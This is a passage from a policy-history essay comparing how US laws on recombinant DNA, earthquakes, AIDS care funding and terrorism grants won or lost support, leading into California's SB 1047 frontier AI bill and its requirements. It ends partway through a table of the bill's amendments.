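Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University and past president of the American Society for Microbiology, helped assemble what he called "an amazing coalition" of more than two dozen scientific groups. The groups objected that Kennedy's commission would create an expensive new bureaucracy with a majority of non-biologists, that his local safety committees would give lay people too much authority, and that the penalties were too severe. Fields reported that they much preferred the House bill, which left authority with the existing department and gave researchers substantial representation on local committees. University lobbyists hoped the Senate would delay a vote until after its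 August recess so that senators could hear from more scientists.

Harvard cared most about preemption. Susan Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a loose group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the preemption clause in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Representative Harley Staggers of West Virginia, who chaired the full Commerce Committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Staff members found errors in the draft, and Rogers wrote another version that restored the clause. A committee aide quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *The best Congress money can buy* called the result "just the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

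Nearly everyone in the debate accepted the NIH guidelines as the national minimum, but they could not agree on whether cities could set stricter rules. Kennedy and environmental groups wanted cities to keep that right. The White House was also reluctant to override Cambridge, which one of its staff thought had found a workable compromise. Many influential senators disagreed with Kennedy.

In September 1977 Kennedy postponed action on his bill, and later withdrew his support. Staggers and Rogers tried again in early 1978 with the two-year interim bill. Fredrickson personally endorsed it as the most promising solution yet, and it cleared the Commerce Committee but never became law. In May Kennedy and another senator asked Califano to impose the guidelines under section 361 instead. Califano's department replied that its lawyers thought this might exceed his authority.

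People close to the bills explain their failure in different ways. Burke Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum he wrote on Rogers's staff, blames the bills' administrative detail, which gave opponents plenty to argue about and led to many amendments. He also thought the most vocal scientists had misunderstood how regulation works and feared repression where none was intended. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) puts some of the blame on animosity between the chairman of the House committee and the chairman of the subcommittee shaping the bill. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technique's benefits had become obvious, since scientists had used it to produce human insulin by 1978.

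These accounts are compatible, because the case for a law weakened while members argued over preemption. Delay would have mattered much less if evidence of danger had been growing, since each month would have strengthened the sponsors' case. Preemption also mattered less once cities had stopped considering bans and NIH had begun to relax its rules.

### Guidelines in place of a law

The NIH guidelines remained the main national rules. NIH enforced them through its grants, which funded much of the research. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this was enough to make most researchers comply. He also credits the committee's public meetings and published records, and its expansion in late 1978 to include more people from outside science. Companies had no legal duty to take part, but several, including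 Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted plans for large-scale production.

The arrangement had weaknesses. Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher, did experiments without NIH's approval, and the alleged violation came to light only when a local citizen complained. NIH and Harvard's medical school later concluded that he had essentially followed the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without authorisation. NIH restricted his grants for the next three years, which was a serious punishment for an academic but would have meant little to a company with its own money.

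NIH loosened the rules at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By about 1982 local institutions had taken over most of the remaining oversight.

There is a good case that Congress was right not to pass a law. The feared epidemic never came, even after laboratories worldwide had adopted the technique under much lighter rules. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by at most two or three years. A statute might well have delayed it longer. By 1979 even Singer was worried that NIH was relaxing its rules too slowly, and Congress would probably have been slower still to loosen a statute. Kennedy's commission would have had its own staff and inspectors, which would have given it a reason to continue after the danger had receded.

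The interim bill was more reasonable than this criticism allows. It would have expired after two years, and it would have let the Secretary exempt experiments quickly once the evidence showed no significant risk. Officials had asked for a law because companies weren't covered, and the bill would have covered them. Fredrickson argued that people should judge Asilomar on what its participants knew in 1975, not on the later benefits or the absence of disasters. By the same standard, a temporary law looks defensible in early 1977, but the need for one was much harder to show by late 1978, when the main fear had been largely dismissed and the guidelines were widely followed.

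### The earthquake law

Earthquake policy is a classic example of what Peter May called a policy without a public. Those pressing for a law in the 1970s were mainly seismologists, structural engineers and government officials, many from California. Two Californians led the effort in Congress, Alan Cranston in the Senate and George Brown in the House. The Senate passed an earlier version in 1976, but the House did not, and supporters brought it back the following year. By then they had an ally in the White House, Carter's science adviser Frank Press, a seismologist who had long argued for a national earthquake programme.

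Nobody could say when the next great American earthquake would happen or whom it would kill, but the supporters could point to earlier ones. The Alaska earthquake of 1964 was one of the largest ever recorded and killed about 130 people there and along the Pacific coast. In February 1971, a moderate earthquake in the San Fernando Valley, on the edge of Los Angeles, killed more than 60, many of them in a veterans' hospital that collapsed. The earthquake also nearly broke a dam above a densely populated area, and slightly longer shaking might have killed thousands. Officials ordered about 80,000 people to leave their homes.

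Events abroad helped too. In February 1975 Chinese officials ordered people out of buildings in Haicheng shortly before a major earthquake, which encouraged American scientists to think that prediction might soon be possible. An earthquake in Guatemala killed about 23,000 people in February 1976, and one at Tangshan in China killed more than 240,000 that July, with no official warning. That year the US Geological Survey also reported that land along the San Andreas Fault near Palmdale, in southern California, appeared to have risen. Many people thought this might signal a coming earthquake, though later researchers attributed much of the apparent rise to surveying errors.

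The bill's supporters could therefore point to a danger, recent deaths and a solution that sounded attainable. The hope of predicting earthquakes was badly mistaken, and seismologists still cannot say when a particular earthquake will strike. But that hope probably helped the bill, since a research programme that might give a warning attracts support more easily than one that produces better hazard maps.

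The Act declared that all 50 states were vulnerable to earthquakes and that at least 39 faced major or moderate risk, which gave members of Congress from outside California a reason to care. It required the president to set up a national programme of research, prediction, planning and public education, and to encourage better building methods. It authorised up to $27.5 million each for the Geological Survey and the National Science Foundation in the first year, rising to $40 million each in the third. The foundation would pass much of its share to university researchers.

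The Act required nothing of builders, landlords, cities or states. Its programme could help write model building codes, but local governments could ignore them. Even new federal buildings were not subject to a general seismic requirement until President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order in January 1990.

The supporters had moved the issue into a cell of James Q. Wilson's table where laws are much easier to pass. A law forcing owners to strengthen old buildings would have put heavy costs on a few people for everyone's benefit. The 1977 Act spread a small cost over all taxpayers and gave a direct benefit to the scientists and engineers who had asked for it. The law's strongest supporters therefore had a good reason to keep working for it, and almost nobody had much reason to stop them. Better knowledge of earthquakes was also useful to the public, so the benefit to these supporters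 does not mean they acted in bad faith.

### Who testifies after a disaster

Thomas Birkland, whose five criteria for a focusing event appeared earlier, tested how such events affect Congress. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) compares testimony to congressional committees on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents. Birkland coded each witness's testimony by subject, by tone, and by whether it centred on a particular event or on the hazard in general. This let him see whether a disaster brought in new groups to testify or only gave the usual groups something new to discuss.

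The makeup of each policy community mattered a great deal. Earthquake hearings attracted scientists, engineers and officials who broadly agreed that the government should do more. No comparable group of professionals lobbied for preventing hurricane damage, and discussion after a storm tended to focus on relief for the places it had hit. Disasters did not produce a lasting citizens' movement in either field. Oil spills set an organised industry against environmental groups, and the tone of the testimony turned against the industry after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989.

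Nuclear power also had organised groups on both sides and a famous accident. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. More than 100,000 people left the area over the following days. Yet witnesses on nuclear power focused their testimony on a particular event much less often than witnesses on oil spills did.

Birkland explains the difference largely by what people could see. The *Exxon Valdez* spill left blackened beaches and dead seabirds, which made it hard for the company to argue that little had happened. At Three Mile Island, most of the damage was inside a sealed building, and the radiation that escaped was invisible. Official studies estimated that nearby residents had received very small doses, and no one died in the accident itself. Opponents of nuclear power could say that the country had narrowly escaped a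 catastrophe, and the industry could reply that the containment building had worked. Both sides had already made up their minds, and each took the accident as further evidence that it was right.

This comparison is only a rough guide to how much an accident matters. Oil spills happen more often than reactor accidents, so witnesses at an oil hearing had more events to talk about. Who testified also depended partly on whom the committee chairman invited. And an accident can change policy even if it has little effect on testimony. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year after the reactor accident, then imposed many new safety requirements, including emergency plans for the surrounding population. It could do so because Congress had given it the authority years earlier.

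The difficulty would have been worse for recombinant DNA. If a laboratory worker had fallen ill in 1977, doctors might have taken months to find out whether an altered organism was the cause, and biologists would have argued about the answer. Advocates who expect a near miss to win them support should consider whether anyone outside the field could recognise it.

### What else differed

The two 1977 cases fit the idea that a law is harder to pass when it regulates someone, but the universities' behavior complicates this. For several months they wanted federal legislation because it would protect them from city councils. They turned against Kennedy's bill over who would control the rules and whether cities could add to them. Most were already following the NIH guidelines and would have had little new to do under the House bill. They seem to have cared less about having to obey a law than about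 who would be in charge of it.

Seismologists agreed that large earthquakes would come but disagreed about when, and about whether prediction would work. Biologists disagreed about whether recombinant DNA was dangerous at all, as AI researchers later did about AI during the debate over SB 1047. By the end of 1977, most prominent biologists thought they had exaggerated the danger. The DNA case therefore only shows the effect of a division in which the worried side steadily loses members, and one that stays even may have a different effect.

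Earthquakes had also killed people within recent memory, while recombinant DNA had harmed nobody. In that sense the earthquake law responded to a proven hazard whose next victims were unknown. The DNA bills competed with guidelines that already did most of what a law would have done, but no similar guidelines competed with the earthquake bill. The earthquake bill also avoided the fight over preemption by leaving building codes to local governments.

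Public attention and presidential support do little to explain the different results. Recombinant DNA drew livelier public attention, with packed hearings in Cambridge and protesters chanting "We shall not be cloned" at the National Academy of Sciences. The Carter administration supported legislation on both subjects.

The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause, but comparing bills on the same hazard helps a little. Kennedy's first DNA bill, in 1975, proposed only a commission to study the issue. It passed the Senate but also died in the House, so regulating nobody was not enough to get a bill through Congress. For earthquakes, the comparison is a Los Angeles ordinance that did regulate building owners. Engineers had known for decades that old brick buildings without steel reinforcement were likely to collapse, and the 1971 San Fernando earthquake had reminded the city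 of the danger. Los Angeles had about 8,000 of these buildings. Their owners objected to the cost of strengthening them, and tenants feared higher rents or eviction. The city council did not require the work until 1981, four years after Congress passed the federal earthquake law, which imposed no requirements on owners.

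## AIDS care in 1990 and terrorism grants in 2001: funding formulas and legislative support

The earthquake law of 1977 paid scientists and imposed no duties on builders or landlords. Two later laws sent money to every state under a funding formula, a statutory rule that divides money among places by a measure such as cases or population. The Ryan White Comprehensive AIDS Resources Emergency (CARE) Act of 1990 paid for the care of people with AIDS, so Congress could divide the money by counting patients. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 paid states to prepare for future terrorist attacks, whose victims could not be counted in advance.

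Both formulas gave members of Congress from places with few AIDS cases or little risk of terrorism a reason to support the spending, but the terrorism formula used a much larger share of the money to do so. In 1994 the six states on the guaranteed minimum for AIDS care received about a third of 1 per cent of the state money. The guaranteed minimums for terrorism took up 40 per cent of the main grant before officials considered population or risk.

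### The stigma of AIDS

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the immune system. The United States had recorded 139,765 cases by the end of June 1990, according to the Centers for Disease Control's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* (1990). Most patients were gay men or people who injected drugs, and many politicians did not want voters to see them helping either group. In 1987 the Senate voted 94 to 2 for an amendment by Jesse Helms of North Carolina barring federal money for AIDS education materials that promoted homosexual activity. Helms also opposed protections for the confidentiality of test results, and negotiators dropped them from a broader AIDS law that Congress passed in 1988.

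Neither law paid for much treatment. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* describes how private insurers dropped patients with HIV or refused to cover their costs, and how other patients lost their insurance when they became too sick to work. Medicaid, the public programme for poor people, covered patients with HIV only if they were extremely poor, had spent nearly everything they owned, or had survived a two-year wait after a diagnosis of full AIDS. Many therefore went without care until they were sick enough for a hospital to admit them.

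This made AIDS a financial problem for city governments and hospitals as well as a medical one, so a legislator who did not want to speak up for gay men could argue for helping an overcrowded public hospital instead. In January 1990 a task force of the House Budget Committee held hearings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and heard from both mayors, health officials, researchers, doctors and the leaders of AIDS organisations. The mayor of Dallas testified in Washington in April.

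### Kennedy, Hatch and the witnesses

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the AIDS care bill on March 6, 1990, with Orrin Hatch, a conservative Republican from Utah. They presented it as disaster relief for cities and modelled its emergency grants to cities on smaller projects that a private foundation and a federal health agency had already tried. Hatch cared most about a second part of the bill, which would pay for care in every state. Utah had few cases and no city likely to qualify for an emergency grant.

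The actress Elizabeth Taylor joined the two senators at the press conference as a representative of the American Foundation for AIDS Research. She also testified that day at a House hearing on children with AIDS, according to the legislative history *Ryan White CARE Act*. Her fame brought reporters to a subject that most celebrities still avoided.

Elizabeth Glaser contracted HIV from a blood transfusion during childbirth in 1981 and unknowingly passed it to her two children. After her daughter Ariel died in 1988, she founded the Pediatric AIDS Foundation and pressed Congress for research on treatment for children. The staff of Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who wrote the House bill, suggested that she approach Norman Lent, a senior Republican on Waxman's committee. She did, and Lent then took charge of the bill's provisions for children and spoke in favour of them on the House floor.

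Ryan White was an Indiana teenager with haemophilia who caught HIV from a contaminated blood product. He became famous for fighting to return to school after officials excluded him. He died on April 8, 1990, aged 18. On April 25, his mother, Jeanne, visited senators to ask them to co-sponsor the AIDS care bill. By the time it reached the floor, it had 66 co-sponsors, enough to defeat a filibuster.

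The AIDS care bill was already moving through Congress when Ryan White died, so his death deserves only part of the credit for the law. A Senate committee had approved the bill four days earlier, and Congress did not put his name on it until May 15. His death and his mother's visits gave senators a sympathetic reason to support it. As with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the sponsors already had a bill that public sympathy could help pass.

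### The votes and the concessions

The Senate voted 95 to 3 to end debate on whether to take up the bill and passed it 95 to 4 on May 16. The House passed its version 408 to 14 on June 13, and President George H. W. Bush signed the compromise on August 18. According to *Capitol Hill Moves to Pass Landmark Legislation*, a federal history of the programme, Helms had conceded the day before the Senate vote that the bill would pass. He and his allies used amendments to make the bill's supporters vote on drug use, infected blood and compulsory testing.

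The sponsors usually answered a harsh amendment with a milder one on the same subject:

| Subject | Opponents' proposal | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug injection (Senate) | No money for needles, or for bleach to clean them; failed 28–70 | No money for distributing needles; 98–0 |
| Infected blood (Senate) | Make it unlawful, in certain circumstances, to donate infected blood or tissue; failed 47–52 | States must show that their laws protect donated blood; 99–0 |
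| Names of people who test positive (House) | Require testing sites to report them to the state | Each state decides; 422–1 |

A senator who voted against Helms could therefore still point to a vote for safe blood. The tactic probably mattered most on Helms's infected blood amendment, which would have passed if three senators had switched their votes. But the ban on needle funding was a loss for public health, because sharing needles was one of the main ways HIV spread.

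The sponsors also accepted less funding. In the House, Republican amendments cut the authorised amount for preventive services from $500 million to $400 million and for emergency relief from $300 million to $275 million, and required states to contribute to some of the programmes. Waxman had wanted Medicaid to cover people with HIV before they became disabled, which would have guaranteed them treatment. Kennedy's committee had no authority over Medicaid, and the Senate committee that did showed no interest, so the early-treatment provision stayed in the bill only as a grant programme.

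### Which patients Congress talked about

In *Social Constructions of People with AIDS*, Donovan (1993) tested Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram's theory that a group's power and public image shape how legislators treat it, and found the Act and the debate over it consistent with the theory. In a later essay, he argues that public discussion divided people with AIDS into the "innocent" and the "guilty", and that lawmakers overwhelmingly justified the bill by talking about innocent women and children. He thinks this helped the bill pass but shut out the concerns of most people who were sick.

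Children made up 2,380 of the 139,765 recorded AIDS cases, or 1.7 per cent. The Ryan White CARE Act required each state to spend at least 15 per cent of its care grant on infants, children, women and families, but it forbade spending on needles for drug users, a much larger group of patients. According to a book excerpt published by Bunk, Senator Jesse Helms exploited the distinction by presenting his amendments as a way to protect Ryan White and other "innocent" victims from gay men and drug users. The author concedes one point to Helms, that White was an unusual patient whose story drew attention away from the groups the disease had hit hardest.

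Waxman, however, asked the House to pass the bill for "those people who are now living with AIDS and HIV", as quoted in *Toward Passage (1986–1990)*.

The formulas also gave patients more equal weight than the speeches did, because a gay man or a drug user with AIDS added as much to a city's caseload as a child did. Congress gave no money to the Act's separate children's programme until fiscal 1994, although it paid for similar work under other laws. In 1992, 31 per cent of the clients of the Act's early-treatment clinics injected drugs, and another 21 per cent were gay or bisexual men who did not. The sympathetic witnesses helped win money for many people whom the speeches barely mentioned. Advocates might reasonably accept that outcome, but it left drug users without one of the services they most needed.

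### How the formulas worked

The statute, U.S. Congress' *Ryan White Comprehensive AIDS Resources Emergency Act of 1990* (1990), created one formula for cities and another for states.

A metropolitan area qualified for emergency money if it had recorded more than 2,000 AIDS cases since reporting began, or at least one case for every 400 residents. Half of the money went out by formula within about three months of becoming available. Congress based 75 per cent of the formula on a city's share of all the cases in qualifying cities and 25 per cent on its cases per resident. Cities competed for the other half of the money by showing severe need and a commitment of their own resources.

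Each city also had to set up a planning council to decide its spending priorities, and the members had to include people with HIV, hospitals, local AIDS organisations and public health officials. This gave the people who depended on the money an official say in how it was spent, and a reason to defend the funding.

Under the state formula, officials multiplied the number of AIDS cases each state had reported in the last two years by the cube root of the ratio of national average income to the state's average income. The cube root kept the adjustment for poverty small. Mississippi's average income was about 71 per cent of the national figure, so it received about 12 per cent more per case than a state with average income. Every state received at least $100,000. States with more than 1 per cent of the national caseload had to add their own money, starting at $1 for every $5 of federal money.

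### San Francisco's share

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later set out the city calculation as an equation. According to GAO's *Ryan White CARE Act of 1990* (1995), officials gave each city a weight:

weight = share of cases × (3 + city's AIDS rate ÷ average AIDS rate)

The 3 and the implied 1 produce the 75–25 split for a city with an average rate. A city's share of the money was its weight divided by the weights of all the cities added together. GAO's figures for December 1993 make it possible to work San Francisco's share for fiscal 1994:

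1. San Francisco had recorded 18,107 of roughly 254,000 cases in the 34 qualifying cities, or 7.13 per cent.
2. Its AIDS rate was about 4.35 times the average for those cities, so its weight was 0.0713 × 7.35, or about 0.52.
3. The weights of all 34 cities added up to about 4.6, which gave San Francisco about 11.4 per cent of the formula money.
4. Congress had appropriated $325.5 million for the city programme. Half of that, $162.75 million, went out by formula, so San Francisco's share was about $18.5 million.

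*Ryan White Comprehensive AIDS Resources Emergency (CARE) Act of 1990* (Graves, 1994) reports that the actual grant was $19,057,000. The small difference is probably because officials had to use case counts from an earlier date. If they had divided the money by cases alone, San Francisco would have received about $11.6 million. Most members of Congress would never have read the rule closely, but it gave the city around $7 million more a year.

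### A reason for every state to vote yes

Sixteen metropolitan areas qualified in the first year. Fourteen were based in nine states, and the other two were Washington, D.C., and San Juan, Puerto Rico. A bill that helped only those areas would have directly benefited the states of only 18 of the 100 senators. The state grants also benefited the other senators' states, which the federal history calls a "wise strategy".

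Some places needed a financial incentive to support AIDS legislation. *From GRID to gridlock*, a study of AIDS bills in Congress, finds that five of the ten members who introduced the most such bills came from California, where much of the early epidemic was concentrated. Wyoming had recorded only 32 cases by June 1990. Malcolm Wallop, one of its senators, proposed letting states with fewer than 100 cases spend the money on other chronic illnesses, but the Senate rejected this by 65 to 33. Wyoming still got its $100,000, about $5,000 for each case it had reported in the previous two years, compared with roughly $1,100 per case across the whole state programme in its first year.

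The $100,000 minimum cost very little. In fiscal 1994 six states received it, for a total of $600,000 out of the $183.9 million appropriated for state care. A grant of that size was large enough for a senator to mention to voters at home, and the minimum took little money from New York or California.

It is hard to say how many votes the state grants won. The House bill passed by a huge margin without Hatch's programme, although it included other grants for states. Senators had several other reasons to vote yes, including the crisis in the hospitals, new drugs that made treatment worth paying for, and Jeanne White's visits. The grants probably did more to attract early co-sponsors than to add votes in the final count.

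Passing the bill also did not settle how much money would arrive. An authorisation sets the amount that Congress may spend on a programme, and a separate appropriation each year provides the actual money. Graves lists both for fiscal 1991:

| Programme | Authorised ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency grants to cities | 275.0 | 87.8 |
| Care grants to states | 275.0 | 87.8 |
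| Early treatment | 305.0 | 44.9 |
| Children's projects and other provisions | 20.0 | 0 |
| Total | 875.0 | 220.5 |

Congress therefore provided about a quarter of what it had authorised. A photograph published with Renfro (2023) shows members of the protest group ACT UP lying around a coffin marked with the Act's name in a New York square in October 1990, before the first grants went out. Even so, the AIDS budget of the Health Resources and Services Administration, which ran the programme, rose more than thirteenfold in a year, from $16.5 million, and the appropriation for the Act reached $579.4 million by fiscal 1994.

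### The Campaign for Fairness

By 1994 the number of qualifying cities had grown to 34, and AIDS organisations elsewhere had begun to compare grants. GAO found that the formulas gave very different amounts for similar patients.

First, officials counted many patients twice. A patient in Los Angeles increased both the city's grant and California's, while a patient in a state with no qualifying city counted only once. States with no qualifying city received about $1,100 per case, while states where most patients lived in a qualifying city received about $2,200. GAO attributed about half of the variation between states to this double counting.

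Second, the city formula counted every case since 1981, and about two-thirds of the people counted had died by the end of 1993. Cities where the epidemic began early therefore received money for patients who had died. The 18 cities that joined in the first two years got about $1,500 per living patient, and the 16 that joined later got about $1,000.

The third problem was that neither formula accounted for local costs. San Francisco received about twice as much per patient as Oakland, across the bay, where care cost about the same.

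These rules had been easier to defend in 1990, when the first cities were facing an emergency, few other places had an organised system of care, and officials already had the cumulative count. But the cities that gained from the rules had little reason to change them.

The AIDS Resource Center of Wisconsin calculated that some states received up to $4,000 more per case than Wisconsin, a much wider difference than the gap in GAO's averages. It asked the AIDS Action Council, the national lobbying group it belonged to, to support a new formula. By the centre's account, large organisations from the well-funded states controlled the council and refused. The centre then organised the Campaign for Fairness, a coalition of AIDS organisations in 47 states, and lobbied Congress and the Clinton administration for two years.

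Groups that had wanted the same law in 1990 were now competing over its money. A coalition from 47 states also had an advantage in the Senate, where the states that lost under the old formula had far more votes than the few that gained.

GAO's *Revising Ryan White Funding Formulas* (March 1996) compared the House and Senate bills to renew the Act. Both bills would narrow the differences between states, and the Senate bill would almost eliminate double counting. President Clinton signed the renewal in May. The Wisconsin centre claimed victory, saying the new formulas sent millions more to its state and many others.

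The older cities kept some of their advantages. U.S. Congress' *Ryan White CARE Act Amendments of 1996* (1996) barred metropolitan areas with fewer than 500,000 people from joining the programme, but exempted those already in it. Later rules also limited how far a city's grant could fall in a year. Such protection made sense because a sudden cut could close clinics. But as late as 2004, San Francisco's grant was still based partly on patients who had died.

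The arguments over measurement have continued. Starting in fiscal 2026, officials are dividing the money by where people with HIV live now instead of where they lived at diagnosis, and phasing in the change over five years. *New Residence-Based Formula for Ryan White HIV/AIDS Program Funding* finds that the new formula matches money to patients more accurately but may strain places that lose funding.

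### Terrorism grants and the guaranteed share

Congress could base an AIDS formula on confirmed cases because people were already sick, but it had no equivalent measure for terrorism. The September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania, but the next attack could happen somewhere else. If Congress had divided preparedness money by past deaths, almost all of it would have gone to two or three places.

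For the terrorism grants, Congress instead guaranteed each state a large minimum share. Section 1014 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on October 26, 2001, created the grants to help states and cities prepare for terrorism. Each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico would receive at least 0.75 per cent of the money, and each of four smaller territories would receive 0.25 per cent. Patrick Leahy, the Senate Judiciary Committee chairman from Vermont, one of the smallest states, wrote the minimum into the bill.

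The Senate approved the Act by 98 to 1 six weeks after the attacks, and almost all of the debate concerned surveillance and police powers. The guarantee was not why the Act passed, but it mattered later, when members tried to change how the money was divided.

Officials gave every state its 0.75 per cent first and divided the rest by population. The 52 larger shares came to 39 per cent of the money and the four small ones to 1 per cent, so 40 per cent went out before anyone counted residents. With the populations in the 2000 census, each $1 billion in grants worked out like this for the smallest state and the largest:

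| | Wyoming | California |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 494,000 | 33.9 million |
| Guaranteed share | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Share of the remaining $600 million | $1.0 million | $71.2 million |
| Total | $8.5 million | $78.7 million |
| Amount per resident | $17.29 | $2.32 |

Wyoming received more than seven times as much per person as California. New York, which terrorists had attacked in both 1993 and 2001, received about $2.50 per person.

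The Act only set a minimum, so officials could have narrowed the gap by dividing all of the money by population and then topping up the states that fell below 0.75 per cent. On the 2000 census figures, that would have moved about 7 per cent of the money from larger places to smaller ones, about half as much as the method they chose. Advocates who write a minimum into a bill should therefore say exactly how officials are to apply it.

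*Challenges in defining an optimal approach to formula-based allocations* finds that guaranteed minimums also produced large differences in federal money per person to prepare for bioterrorism and other public health emergencies, and that the formula did not adjust for local costs or resources.

### Votes or risk

The per-person figures look like evidence that senators from small states took money from places in real danger. In *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999), the political scientists Frances Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer showed that small states tend to receive more federal money per head because every state has two senators. The later fight over terrorism grants fit this pattern. In 2005 the House, where seats depend on population, voted overwhelmingly for a much lower minimum grant per state. The Senate preferred a higher one, and they did not agree on a change that year.

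However, a statistical comparison of states cannot easily show what motivated the legislators. A small state gets more money per resident from any equal minimum and also has more senators per resident, so the two are correlated whatever anyone intended. A fair test would need to examine whether officials distributed the money under their discretion according to danger or political influence.

The minimum also had a public-safety justification. A team that can handle a chemical attack needs much the same equipment in Wyoming as in California, however few people it protects. Small states have dams, military bases and nuclear sites, and attackers may look for weaker targets if the government protects only the famous ones. These are good reasons to give every state something, but they do not justify setting the amount at 0.75 per cent or raising it automatically whenever Congress spent more.

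The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that investigated the attacks, recommended in July 2004 that the money be distributed strictly according to risk and vulnerability. It placed New York and Washington at the top of any list and warned that Congress "should not use this money as a pork barrel".

The government was already basing more of its funding on risk. It began a separate programme for high-risk cities in 2003, and from fiscal 2006 it used estimates of risk, instead of population, to divide the state money left after the guaranteed shares. In 2007 Congress cut the guaranteed minimum to 0.375 per cent, falling to 0.35 per cent by 2012, but calculated it on the combined funding for the state and city programmes. Under the new law, a state received extra money only if its risk-based grant fell short of the minimum.

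Estimates of risk were also disputed. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security cut New York City's grant by about 40 per cent, after an assessment that listed no national monuments or icons in the city. That year the department's inspector general reported that its database of possible targets included 8,591 sites in Indiana and 5,687 in New York State. Among the entries were a petting zoo and a mule parade. States had supplied much of the list and interpreted the instructions differently.

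A case count can also be wrong. The AIDS formula counted patients who had died, but auditors could find that error and measure its effect. Nobody could check a score for the risk of an attack in the same way, since years without an attack might follow even a correct estimate. A formula for a danger with no cases therefore has to rely on an indirect measure, such as population or an expert's judgment, and each choice favours different states. Legislators may settle on equal shares partly because everyone can see how they work.

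### Spending laws and laws that regulate

Congress renewed the CARE Act in 1996, 2000, 2006 and 2009, and by 2011 it served more than half a million people with low incomes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Ryan White HIV/AIDS Program* (2011). Its appropriation had reached $2.29 billion in fiscal 2010. The formula helped the act last, since every state had clinics and officials that relied on the money. Patients also still needed treatment, and they could tell Congress what would happen if the money stopped. When a disaster never happens, there are no victims to argue for the money spent preparing for it, though the police and fire departments that receive it may lobby just as hard.

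The CARE Act also faced no industry opposition, because it required no company to change a product. Hospitals stood to gain, since the grants paid for care that many had been giving free. The cost to each taxpayer was too small for most to notice. In James Q. Wilson's terms, this was much closer to client politics than to the entrepreneurial politics of a law that regulates firms. Opponents could criticize the patients or the amount of money, and the sponsors could respond by lowering the amount.

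A frontier AI law imposes duties on a few developers, and a grant to every state would not reduce the burden on them. The grant might give other groups a reason to support the bill, as CalCompute, the public computing project in SB 53, offered something to university researchers. But a developer that objects to publishing a safety framework will still object, and legislators who like the grants may offer to pass them alone. The sponsors would then have to decide whether to accept a law without the safety duties.

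Congress can use grants to influence behaviour, but only that of the recipients. The CARE Act required states to show that their laws protected donated blood, and federal officials later tried to use broadband money in a similar way against state AI laws. Frontier model developers earn most of their income from sources other than federal grants, so the threat of losing one would give them little reason to accept a safety rule.

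## California's SB 1047, 2024: passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor

SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature in August 2024, before any frontier model had caused a catastrophe. Legislators could not identify people who had been harmed, or were about to be, and who could speak for themselves at a hearing. The bill would have regulated some of the state's richest companies, and it guaranteed nobody any money. The earlier cases suggest that such a bill usually fails in the legislature, but this one reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it on September 29.

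Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, represents San Francisco, where several of the leading AI companies are based. In 2023 he went to "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. The *New York Times* traced the bill to those meetings, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander favoured the bill, and most of his account comes from anonymous supporters.

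### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model (one trained further on new data) if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" for a catastrophe. Like SB 53 later, the bill covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes by poorly supervised models, but it also included other harms of comparable severity. Cyberattacks and crimes had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, half the figure in SB 53. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

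The bill would have required a developer to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

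From 2026, each developer would also have needed a yearly audit of its safety practices by an outside body. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and they could not have punished employees who told the state about concerns over critical harm. Data centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

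The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders.

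### Ten rounds of amendments

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a copy of the legislature's action log, lists ten amended versions of the bill. The spring version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, set no minimum cost and also covered models that used less computing but could reasonably be expected to perform as well. By June Wiener had dropped that clause and added the $100 million minimum, which let him promise start-ups that the bill would not regulate them.

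The other main changes came over the summer. The middle column below draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and on a digest of the July text by Open States, a site that tracks legislation.

| | June or July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
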